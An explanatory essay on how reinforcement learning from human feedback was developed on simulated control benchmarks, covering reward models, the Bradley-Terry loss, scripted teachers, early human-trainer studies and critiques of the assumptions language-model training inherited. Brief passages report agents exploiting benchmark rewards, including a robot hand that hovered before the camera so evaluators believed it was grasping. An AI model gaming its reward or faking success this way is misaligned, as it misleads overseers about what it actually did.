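# How Control Benchmarks Shaped the Assumptions of Human Feedback Research

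## How a machine learns a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine toward a goal that nobody has written as a formula. People pick the better of two samples of the machine's behavior. A function called the reward model learns from many such picks to give any behavior a score, and the machine then trains to get a high score. Researchers developed the method largely on control benchmarks, which are standard simulated tasks, such as making a robot walk, that come with a programmed score. AI companies later adopted it for language models, which have no programmed score for a good answer.

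### A walking robot and its score

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner, called the agent, takes an action. Its surroundings, called the environment, change in response, and a number called the reward measures how well that step went. The robot in Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, one of a library of test tasks, is a typical agent. It is a flat, two-legged figure with seven body parts. At each step it receives 17 numbers, which are the positions and velocities of those parts, and outputs six torques for its joints. A physics simulator then computes where the body is 0.008 seconds later. The rule that turns the 17 numbers into six torques is called the policy, and training changes that rule.

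The reward for one step of walking is a short piece of code:

$$\text{reward} = 1 \;(\text{if healthy}) + \text{forward speed} - 0.001 \times (\text{sum of squared torques})$$

"Healthy" means that the torso is between 0.8 and 2 meters above the ground and tilts by no more than one radian. A step at two meters per second, with every torque at half strength, earns 1 + 2 − 0.0015, or slightly under 3 points. A robot that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points, and one that walks at one meter per second earns about 2,000.

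This arrangement is called a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it by six items: the possible states, the possible actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the walker stumbled a second ago, the stumble affects the next state only through the walker's current position and speed. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards, with each reward *h* steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power *h*. At γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps ahead counts as about 0.37 of a point now.

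Someone has to program the score that researchers treat as the ground-truth reward, the correct statement of what they want, so it depends on that person's choices and can contain bugs. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) scored a similar walker differently, combining an upright torso, a minimum height and forward speed into a number between 0 and 1. Until its fifth version, the Farama walker had a bug that gave the robot the health bonus even when it was unhealthy.

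### Why designers wanted to replace the written reward

Walking is an easy case because the simulator already tracks speed and height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two harder examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A reward for either task would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how. A rough approximation is risky because the agent will find whatever behavior scores highest, even if the designer never intended it.

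This happens in simple tasks too. Tassa and colleagues found it "surprisingly easy" to write control tasks that agents could solve by what they called cheats. They therefore ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised the design until the physics was not exploitable and at least one agent solved the task correctly. So the rewards in a published benchmark have already been debugged against the designers' intentions, unlike a newly written reward for scrambling eggs.

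The best-known example is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do a backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it learned from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip. Their formula multiplied backward rotation by a factor made up of height, joint effort and backward sliding, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Those weights don't follow from the idea of a backflip. The robot trained with this formula did flip, but less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons.

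Comparisons also had advantages over other forms of human input. People can demonstrate a task only if their bodies can do something similar, which rules out demonstrations for robots with many joints and no human shape. Scoring every step by hand was impractical because the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Scoring short clips would take less work, but the 2017 team found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Most people can say which of two gaits is worse more easily than they can decide whether a stumbling gait deserves a 4 or a 5.

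Learning from comparisons shifts the difficulty from specifying the goal to judging the behavior. In one of OpenAI's tasks, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, and evaluators approved even though it only appeared to be grasping it. The team had to add visual cues to the scene so that people could judge depth.

### The training loop

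The walker in this example has no programmed reward. It starts with a random policy and flails. The algorithm cuts short segments from the record of the walker's movements and shows a teacher two of them side by side. In the 2017 work, each segment was a clip of one to two seconds. The teacher can prefer one, call them equal, or say they cannot be compared, in which case the algorithm discards the pair.

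Each answer goes into a database, and the reward model, a neural network, adjusts its parameters to fit the answers collected so far. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's output in place of a programmed reward. As the walker improves, it produces new kinds of movement, and the teacher receives new pairs to compare. Christiano and colleagues ran the three processes at the same time, so the agent never waits for a person. People needed to judge less than 1 percent of the agent's experience.

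*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* chose which pairs to show people by fitting several reward models to different random samples of their earlier answers and picking the pairs on which the models disagreed most. The paper describes this method as a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

The questions also have to continue throughout training. A reward model fitted only to the agent's early attempts has no data on later behavior, and an agent trained against it can end up doing something bizarre that the model happens to rate well. But continued questioning keeps changing the reward, so the 2017 team chose training algorithms that could tolerate the changes.

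An experiment that tests whether an agent can learn a goal from comparisons must not reveal that goal in other ways. As the appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* explains, the standard robot tasks end an episode when the robot falls, which itself hints that falling is bad. The researchers replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. They also removed the penalty for large torques from the programmed reward, because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

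### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To fit a reward model, the algorithm needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of the rewards that the model assigns to the steps of two segments. Such a sum is the segment's partial return. The probability that the teacher prefers the first segment is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

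If the sums are 3 and 2, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73 percent. Sums of 103 and 102 give the same probability because the gap is the same. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward, so the team rescaled the reward model's output before training on it.

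The reward model learns by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that came back:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\, \mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1) \,\big]$$

The loss adds up a term for every pair in the database. For each pair, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the teacher chose the first segment, and the reverse if the teacher chose the second. Both are 0.5 for a tie. When the two segments have sums of 3 and 2, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the teacher chose the segment with the higher sum and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the teacher chose the other. Theteacher's disagreement with the model also has a larger effect on the parameters, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the sums is 0.73 in size after a disagreement and 0.27 after an agreement.

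The formula penalizes mistakes heavily when the gap between scores is wide. If a teacher makes one mistake on a pair that the model scores 10 points apart, the loss is 10, which is enough to distort the fit. People still make some mistakes on easy choices, so the 2017 team assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. The last column below shows the effect of this assumption.

| Gap between sums | Chance of preferring the higher | Loss if the teacher agrees | Loss if the teacher disagrees | Loss on disagreement, with 10% random answers |
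|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

This arithmetic is based on the assumption that people judge a clip by adding up the reward in it. They might instead judge it by, for example, regret, which is how far the choices in the clip fall short of the best possible ones.

### The scripted teacher

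On a control benchmark, a program can answer the questions in place of a person, because it can use the programmed score even if the agent cannot see it. Such a program is called a scripted teacher, and the 2017 paper called its version a synthetic oracle. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, gives the exact rule, which is to add up the true rewards in each segment and choose the segment with the higher sum.

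The scripted teacher is more decisive than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. It always picks the option with the larger true sum, whether the sums are 3 and 2 or 3 and 2.999. Lee and colleagues relate the teacher to the model by multiplying the sums by a "rationality constant" β. With sums of 3 and 2, the teacher picks the larger 50 percent of the time at β = 0, 73 percent at β = 1, and 99.3 percent at β = 5. As β grows without limit, it becomes the scripted teacher.

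Researchers use programs in place of human labelers partly because programs are faster. The contractors in the 2017 study took three to five seconds to answer an average query, while a program answers at once. Wages for a single run were modest, since its authors estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. But a fair comparison of algorithms takes many runs. Testing one algorithm on B-Pref's four tasks with six kinds of simulated teacher, and running each combination ten times, takes 240 runs. Even at an hour of labeling per run, that would take one person six working weeks.

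A scripted teacher also makes results easy to grade. The score that produced the teacher's answers can also measure the finished agent, so Lee and colleagues divide the agent's average return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A walker that earns 1,800 points where direct training earns 2,000 gets 0.9. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gives the same two reasons for using video games: objective evaluation and faster experiments. When the teacher is a real person, agents can't be graded this way because nobody has access to that person's reward function. In those cases, Christiano and colleagues could only watch videos of the result, though they noted that "this is the situation where our approach would be practically useful."

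Researchers who used scripted teachers often called them a simplification. Lee and colleagues said it was unrealistic to test only on ideal teachers, and built versions that make mistakes or judge a clip mostly by its end. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports scripted-teacher results only for reference, after experiments with human labels. The rule stayed in use, and *RIME* (2024), a method for coping with faulty labels, uses it to define its oracle teacher.

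### The same method for language models

In the language-model version, two answers to the same prompt replace the walker's two clips. A labeler, a person whose comparisons go into the training data, chooses the better answer. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is usually itself a language model, modified to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Its loss is the one given above, with each answer's score in place of the segment's sum, so scores of 3 and 2 again mean a 73 percent chance of preferring the first. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each answer as a whole, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. Developers today combine this with other kinds of training, including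 training on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as comparing an answer to a math problem with the known answer.

### Three assumptions

Most of these techniques already existed when researchers first applied the method to language. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) warns that assumptions from earlier technologies can resurface as blind spots in the method. Three of these assumptions matter most here.

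One assumption is that there is a known ground truth, meaning that every behavior has a correct score that researchers can look up to check whether training worked. This is true of the walker if we accept the programmed reward as the goal. It is doubtful that an answer to a question about grief or politics has a single correct score, let alone one that anyone could look up.

Another assumption is that labelers are rational, meaning that their choices follow from a hidden score. The scripted teacher meets the strict version of this assumption because it never errs. The Bradley-Terry model requires only a looser version, in which people err at random, and less often as the gap between the two options' scores widens. A labeler who reliably prefers the longer answer, whatever its merits, satisfies neither version unless length is part of what that person values.

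The last is a fixed environment. The rules that determine the results of actions don't change while the agent learns, and neither does the standard for judging those results. For the walker, gravity stays the same throughout training, and friction changes only when the maintainers release a new version. People's preferences, however, change with experience, as Lambert and colleagues point out, and that experience may now include talking to the model.

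## Preference learning in simulated robots and games, 2008 to 2021

Years before the 2017 work on comparisons, researchers watched people train simulated agents and found that the trainers didn't give rewards in the way the learning algorithms were designed for. These trainers sent the agent a number after it acted, rather than comparing two clips. The results are still relevant to whether labelers are rational and whether their standards stay fixed, and they came from the same sort of small simulated task later used to develop preference learning.

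### How people taught

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to train a simulated robot named Sophie to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Participants could drag the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 and click on an object to attach the reward to it, but they could not tell Sophie what to do. Earlier systems had fed such rewards into a standard learning algorithm as if they came from the environment, and the study tested whether the rewards people give match that assumption.

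A standard reinforcement learning algorithm treats a reward as a judgment of what the agent has just done, but many participants used rewards to suggest what it should do next. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie, the simulated robot, was facing it. An empty bowl is no progress toward a cake, so rewarding it makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. On average, 69.8 percent of participants' rewards were positive, and most participants gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Participants also gave more rewards per action as the session went on, apparently because they came to see that the feedback was working. All but one still taught Sophie the task, so these habits did not prevent learning in a kitchen this small.

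*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) presents a method for learning from people who "do not have a consistent reward function". An animal trainer, for example, rewards a rough version of a trick at first and later rewards only a better one. Knox and Stone called human reward a moving target and wanted a learning rule that gives recent feedback more weight. Their agent learns to predict the reward the trainer will give for each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores later rewards because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer has already considered the action's consequences.

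Nine people trained this agent to play Tetris, four of them with no background in computer science. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while an earlier program that learned without a teacher had needed 120 games to reach 50. The human-trained agent learned faster but reached a lower peak than programs that practiced for thousands of games, which eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Feedback fell sharply after the third game, and most trainers had quit by the end of the fifth, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

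A year later, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) added an experiment in which 19 people trained agents on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb out. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge individual actions, so the algorithm spread each feedback signal evenly over the car's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

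This second paper also shows how a programmed score got into studies with real people. Ideally, the researchers would have graded the agent against the trainer's own reward function, but they considered that "impractical to impossible". Instead, they told the trainers to aim for the highest score in the environment, hid that score from the agent, and used it to grade the result, so the trainers taught the benchmark's goal instead of their own. Knox and Stone also said they had not experimentally tested their claim about moving targets.

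MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's current behavior in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from an electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers had scripted the dog's routes. In the first two rounds, it cut straight through the green squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route, depending on the trainer's group. In the third round, it took the roundabout route for every group.

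The first step of that third round was identical for everyone. Trainers who had seen the bad dog gave it 9.8 on average, those who had seen the mediocre dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8. Individual answers varied a lot, with a standard deviation above 20 in each group. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, but the bad dog's trainers clearly differed from everyone else. People rewarded a step when it improved on what they had seen before and punished it otherwise.

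MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that human feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, and $V$ is the expected return if it follows $\pi$ from the start. Suppose a bad route is worth 2 points, a mediocre one 6 and the best one 9. The mediocre route has an advantage of about 6 − 2 = 4 for a dog that nearly always takes the bad route, but about 6 − 9 = −3 for a dog that nearly always takes the best one. Once the dog always takes the best route, the advantage of taking it is zero and the praise stops. An algorithm that treats this feedback as a fixed reward can then unlearn the skill, and MacGlashan and colleagues report a case in which this happened to TAMER on a physical robot. Their own algorithm, which treats feedback as an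 advantage, taught the robot five behaviors.

Comparisons avoid part of this trouble. If a teacher's standards rise, both clips look worse by the same amount, so the preference between them doesn't change. A teacher also can't be generous to both clips at once. But a teacher who cares about improvement could still prefer a robot getting up from a fall to one already shuffling along. None of these three groups studied comparisons.

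### Rankings from a programmed expert

A French group had meanwhile developed a method in which the teacher only ranks behaviors. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote *APRIL* (2012) with swarms of robots in mind. A swarm's goal belongs to the whole group, so an expert can hardly write a reward for an individual robot or show it what to do, but can often say which of two attempts looked better. In the loop the researchers had introduced in 2011, a robot demonstrates a behavior, the expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and picks something new to try. This simple model grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, gave each cluster a weight, and scored a run by the share of time spent in each.

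The 2012 paper added a way to choose the demonstrations whose ranking would be most useful, and tested it on two simulated problems. A rule supplied the rankings instead of a human expert, "for the sake of reproducibility". On Mountain Car, the rule ranked runs by how soon they reached the top, or how close they came to it. On a model of cancer treatment, it ranked them by the sum of tumor size and drug toxicity after 12 months, with the lowest sum ranked best, and the same sum was used to measure success. After about 15 rankings, the method matched one that had started from an expert's demonstration.

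Each of those results is an average over 101 runs. At 15 rankings per run, one curve on a graph takes about 1,500 rankings, and the cancer problem had four curves, one for each noise level. Given that number, it is understandable that no oncologist was asked to provide the rankings. Akrour and colleagues wrote that human preferences are likely to be noisy, and that an expert might like or dislike a whole trajectory because of a fragment of it, which a sum over the trajectory would not capture.

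Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, cut down what the expert has to watch. They proposed pairs of short runs from the same starting point, often only ten steps long, because people would find short runs easier to judge than complete ones. They too tested the idea on a program. Their "automated expert" had a hand-designed policy that was close to the best possible. It measured how far each run strayed from what that policy would have done, and usually preferred the run that strayed less. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two distances, the chance that it preferred the first run was

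$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_2 - d_1}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ, the amount of noise, was 1. A difference of 1 gives the better run an 84 percent chance, and a difference of 0.1 gives it only 54 percent. So this teacher made mistakes, mostly on close calls, much as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. It did not add up rewards, however. Its standard was closeness to an ideal policy, which is nearer in spirit to regret than to partial return.

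The method learned the target behavior on all four tasks: Mountain Car, a balancing pole, a bicycle and a swinging two-link robot. The programmed rewards served only to grade the result. On Mountain Car, 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones. The test's weakness is that the learner interpreted the expert's answers with the same formula that produced them, so its assumptions about the expert were true by construction. Christiano and colleagues later wrote that the approach was "never tested with real human feedback".

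### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* combined Akrour's loop with questions close to Wilson's, and put the questions to people who knew nothing about the algorithm. The tasks were also much harder. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, while the new robots had dozens. Because the clips were short, the 2017 experiments could use about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's with less than ten times as much human time. Unlike Wilson, the team did not assume that they could reset the simulator to any state, so the two clips in a pair generally began from different situations, which makes a preference between them harder to interpret.

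The experiments covered seven Atari video games and eight robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The researchers compared agents trained on human labels, on labels from the synthetic oracle described earlier, and on the programmed score through ordinary reinforcement learning. They graded every agent by that score, but the agents trained on labels never saw it.

| Experiment | Who answered | Labels | Runs averaged |
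|---|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | Contractors, except for an author on two tasks | 700 | 1 |
| Eight robot tasks | Synthetic oracle | 350, 700 or 1,400 | 5 |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 | 1 |
| Seven Atari games | Synthetic oracle | Several amounts, including 3,300 | 3 |
| Tests of design choices, robots | Synthetic oracle | 700 | 5 |
| Tests of design choices, Atari | Synthetic oracle | 5,500 | 3, with a minor exception |
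| New behaviors with no programmed score | The authors | About 800 to 1,300 | Shown on video |

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded any behavior that usually comes before a high score. The conference version of the paper adds more mundane possible explanations, such as a subtle change in the scale of the rewards.

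Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. Where they were least efficient, 700 human labels worked about as well as 350 synthetic ones. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which did significantly better with human labels. This suggests that human labels were not just a noisy copy of the synthetic ones. Ant probably did better because the researchers had asked people to favor clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. The programmed reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it helped less.

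The games were harder, and even perfect synthetic labels often fell short of training on the true score. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched it. On Seaquest and Qbert the agents got close but learned more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never caught up. Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. The team offered three possible reasons for the gap between human and synthetic labels, which the experiment can't separate: labeling errors, disagreement between contractors who worked on the same run, and contractors who labeled in bursts, so that too many of their answers covered one phase of training.

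On Qbert, in which a character hops around a pyramid and changes the color of its blocks, the agent with human teachers never got past the first level. The team suspected that clips of one or two seconds are confusing in that game. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent with human teachers beat the one that trained on the true score with the same algorithm. Random driving rarely overtakes anyone, so the true score gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from, but people tended to reward any progress toward passing a car. As in the Ant result, the agent earned a higher true score when people rewarded something other than that score.

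Each human result comes from a single run, and the paper reports that training was less stable and more variable with learned rewards than with true ones. A second run with new contractors might have changed the ranking on some tasks. Because time was short, an author who knew the algorithm labeled Cheetah and Reacher, a robot arm task. On Hopper, one contractor strayed from the labeling schedule and progress was irregular. The paper therefore gives good evidence that people can teach these tasks, but weaker evidence about how people compare with the oracle on any one task.

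### The labelers' instructions

The contractors followed specific instructions, printed in the appendix to the 2017 paper, rather than their own ideas of what good walking looks like. For the walker, the first priority was that the robot's center should move to the right, with its height as the tiebreaker. The cheetah should move right as fast as possible. For Reacher, the green dot on the arm should stay near the red one, and a clip in which it was near for a while and then far counted as worse than one in which it stayed at a middling distance.

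That last rule covers how people should combine the moments in a clip as well as what they should value. A penalty on squared distance would produce the same ranking. An arm that spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2 has an average squared distance of 2, while an arm that stays at distance 1 has an average squared distance of 1.

Other instructions dealt with habits like those Thomaz and colleagues had seen in the kitchen study. Contractors were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and judge only what they saw in it. For Atari, they were to ignore how the agent had reached its situation and give no extra credit for having more lives left. If a clip began just after the character had died, they were to treat it as average play. They also had to play each game for five minutes before labeling.

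Giving the contractors a written summary of the benchmark's goal is sensible experimental practice, but it limits what the comparison with the oracle can tell us. Where they did nearly as well as the oracle, the result shows that people can apply a stated standard quickly and fairly reliably, but not that comparisons capture a goal that the labelers hold themselves and have never put into words. Knox and Stone's trainers were in the same position in 2009.

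### Keeping the goal hidden

The researchers also guarded against leaks in the Atari games. These games show the score on the screen, and a reward model could in principle have learned to read it, so the researchers covered it with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. As with the robots' falls, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended, and instead included a penalty in the oracle's score in every game except Pong.

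These edits make the test fairer and show that the team had considered how a benchmark can reveal its goal. The team also changed the goal itself by dropping the torque penalty, writing that rewards with such a penalty were "not good representatives of human preferences". The true reward in these experiments was therefore a version of the benchmark's score that the team had limited to what a labeler could observe.

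### Errors, bizarre play and goals without a score

The 2017 paper is open about several places where its assumptions didn't hold. One is the rationality of labelers. With the assumed 10 percent chance of a random answer, the predicted probability becomes

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

because half of the random answers go to each clip. A 73 percent chance of preferring the better clip drops to 71 percent, and however large the gap in scores, the chance never rises above 95 percent. This correction covers a labeler whose attention wanders. It doesn't cover one who makes the same mistake every time, since it assumes that the errors favor neither clip.

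The researchers also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Researchers therefore have to keep collecting labels throughout training. In the Atari experiments, they also trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight.

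This resembles Knox and Stone's preference for recent feedback, but for a different reason. Knox and Stone expected the teacher's standards to change, while the 2017 team worried that the agent's behavior would change and old clips would no longer resemble it. That could happen just as easily with a teacher whose standards were fixed. The tests of design choices couldn't have revealed problems caused by changing standards, because they all used the oracle, whose standard never changes.

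Most of those tests removed one part of the method at a time. One replaced comparisons with the true total score of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On the games, neither version was consistently better. The team did, however, base the length of the clips on watching people. Labelers needed a moment to understand even short clips, and beyond a certain length, labeling time grew in proportion to clip length. The team aimed for the shortest clips past that point.

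The final experiments had no true score. Besides the backflip, the authors used 800 comparisons to teach the Cheetah robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro car to keep level with other cars. The driving agent stayed almost exactly alongside the others for much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior. Videos are the only evidence for these results, and the authors, who were presumably best placed to make the method work, made the comparisons themselves.

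### Scripted teachers after 2017

The follow-up on Atari, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, addressed the amount of human time needed for training. Its agent first learned to imitate a human player, then improved on the imitation using a reward model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, because a person can convey more by playing than by choosing between clips. The paper puts both the "true" reward and the "synthetic" preferences in quotation marks, so the researchers evidently didn't equate a game's score with a person's wishes. They still used the score because it made experiments faster and allowed objective grading.

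By then researchers were using the scripted teacher to try out ideas quickly, which meant it could shape a method before any person had labeled a clip. Earlier, Akrour and colleagues had used it to make an experiment repeatable, and in the main results of 2017 it had served as a comparison for human labelers, with both sets of results on the same graphs.

By 2021, the field was trying to make better use of the teacher's answers, as *PEBBLE* shows. In the 2017 robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained agent, so with 700 labels the teacher answered about 175 questions about robots moving at random. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores without a teacher, using a built-in reward for varied experience. The clips therefore show more distinct behavior when the questions begin, and the answers carry more information.

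PEBBLE then alternates between learning the reward from a teacher's preferences and training the agent on it. Like many efficient algorithms, it stores and reuses past experience. Because the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates them with the latest version so that the agent can safely learn from old experience.

The description of the method calls this a "non-stationary reward function", meaning that the machine's estimate of what the teacher wants changes over time. Relabeling does not account for changes in the teacher's own standards. A teacher might praise a clumsy step in the first hour and punish it in the third, as the dog trainers did. A scripted teacher never changes its standards this way, so a method can do very well on the benchmark without being able to handle a teacher who does.

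In 2021, B-Pref made the scripted teacher part of a standard benchmark and gave it several kinds of built-in error. Other branches of interactive learning had also come to rely on simulated people. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes policy shaping, a method that infers the behavior a person wants from their criticism of single actions. Experiments on policy shaping had used a simulated oracle instead of human users, and the survey called for tests with real users.

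## Three views of what language-model training inherited

Researchers who moved RLHF from robots and games to language models kept much of the method, and they disagree about which assumptions came with it. Some think it carried over assumptions that were true of a simulated walker but are false of a conversation. Others trace the same assumptions to economics, long before anyone trained a robot on comparisons. The people who built the benchmarks mostly acknowledged their shortcuts and thought them worth taking.

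### Premises that were true of control

Lambert and colleagues start with the algorithms RLHF uses to train a policy, which came from control theory, the study of how to steer a system toward a target. Success in that field usually has a clear definition. An engineer who wants a machine to use as little energy as possible can often calculate the minimum and compare the machine's energy use with it. Nobody can calculate the best possible answer to a question about grief, but developers kept much the same methods for raising the score when they turned to language. Lambert and colleagues consider this shift from control to language the "primary risk" of learning human preferences for language models.

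Robot control research and language-model training share at least one algorithm. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 method for their robot benchmark with Proximal Policy Optimization, which Lambert and colleagues name as a popular algorithm for language models. But a shared algorithm doesn't prove shared beliefs, so the case for inherited assumptions depends on what the older methods need in order to work.

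Much of reinforcement learning relies on an equation that Richard Bellman published in 1957. It defines the value of a state, which is the most reward an agent can expect from there on, in terms of the states that might come next:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

$R$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $P$ is the probability of each next state $s'$, and γ is the discount factor. If the best action earns 1 point and always leads to a state worth 10, then at γ = 0.99 the present state is worth 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. The agent can keep using that figure only while $R$ and $P$ stay the same, as they do for the walker. According to Lambert and colleagues, the field therefore came to expect rewards that are "stable and determinative". But people's preferences drift, sometimes within a single labeling session. RLHF datasets treat each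 judgment as independent, even though someone who has just read fifty answers may judge the next one differently.

Language-model training uses less of this machinery than robot training does. Developers usually set the discount factor to 1 and treat a whole answer as a single action, as the same paper explains, so there is no chain of future states to value. This removes one calculation that changes in the world could make inaccurate, but it also means that training doesn't account for how an answer affects the person who reads it.

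Lambert and colleagues sort the premises behind RLHF into assumptions and presumptions. Assumptions are explicit premises that some academic field states and defends. Presumptions are implicit, and people adopt them by following common practice. The paper lists four assumptions and six presumptions, and these are the ones that bear most directly on a known ground truth, rational labelers and a fixed environment:

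| Premise | Kind | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| All preferences and goals can be quantified and measured | Assumption | Known ground truth |
| A higher reward means better behavior | Assumption | Known ground truth |
| Reward maximization problems have optimal solutions | Assumption | Known ground truth |
| One model can represent many users by aggregating their preferences | Presumption | Known ground truth |
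| Pairwise preferences are a suitable basis for human values | Presumption | Rational labelers |
| Reward functions still work as targets when preferences shift with time and context | Presumption | Fixed environment |

The distinction helps explain how a blind spot could form. Economists have long argued about whether anyone can add up different people's preferences, and those who do it know they are taking a side. A developer who pools comparisons from many labelers into one reward model takes the same side, but can do so without noticing. Problems are therefore more likely to go unnoticed in presumptions.

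None of the ten premises states that labelers are rational. The paper discusses rationality mainly in relation to economics and decision theory, so its case against control is strongest on ground truth and stability.

The paper uses historical evidence to show that the tools came from fields with clear goals. It then poses questions for developers to investigate, such as whether paid workers follow their instructions or their own values. It reports no experiment in which a language model went wrong because of an assumption inherited from control research. One of its complaints is instead that RLHF research did not adopt a good practice from the older field. Reinforcement learning researchers routinely publish learning curves, which show how performance changed during training, while RLHF papers often gave only a final accuracy figure.

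Lambert's textbook keeps most of the history. It came out in print in July 2026, and a further web edition is dated August 12. Its chapter on preferences presents RLHF as the meeting point of three areas: the study of human preferences in philosophy, economics and related fields; optimal control and reinforcement learning; and deep learning. Lambert still writes that this mixed history leads to presumptions that "often do not apply in practice", and that preferences drift where rewards were expected to stay fixed. The chapter no longer has the numbered premises or the sentence about the primary risk. A textbook has a different purpose from a critical paper, so these omissions don't show that he changed his mind.

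Lambert also asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both in the chapter for readers to compare. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, the question of which poem is better has no correct answer. He adds that people who use RLHF mostly try to improve a model's performance on specific skills and don't measure how well it matches particular values. If that is right, many of them may never have believed that the reward model captured human values.

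### An older source in economics

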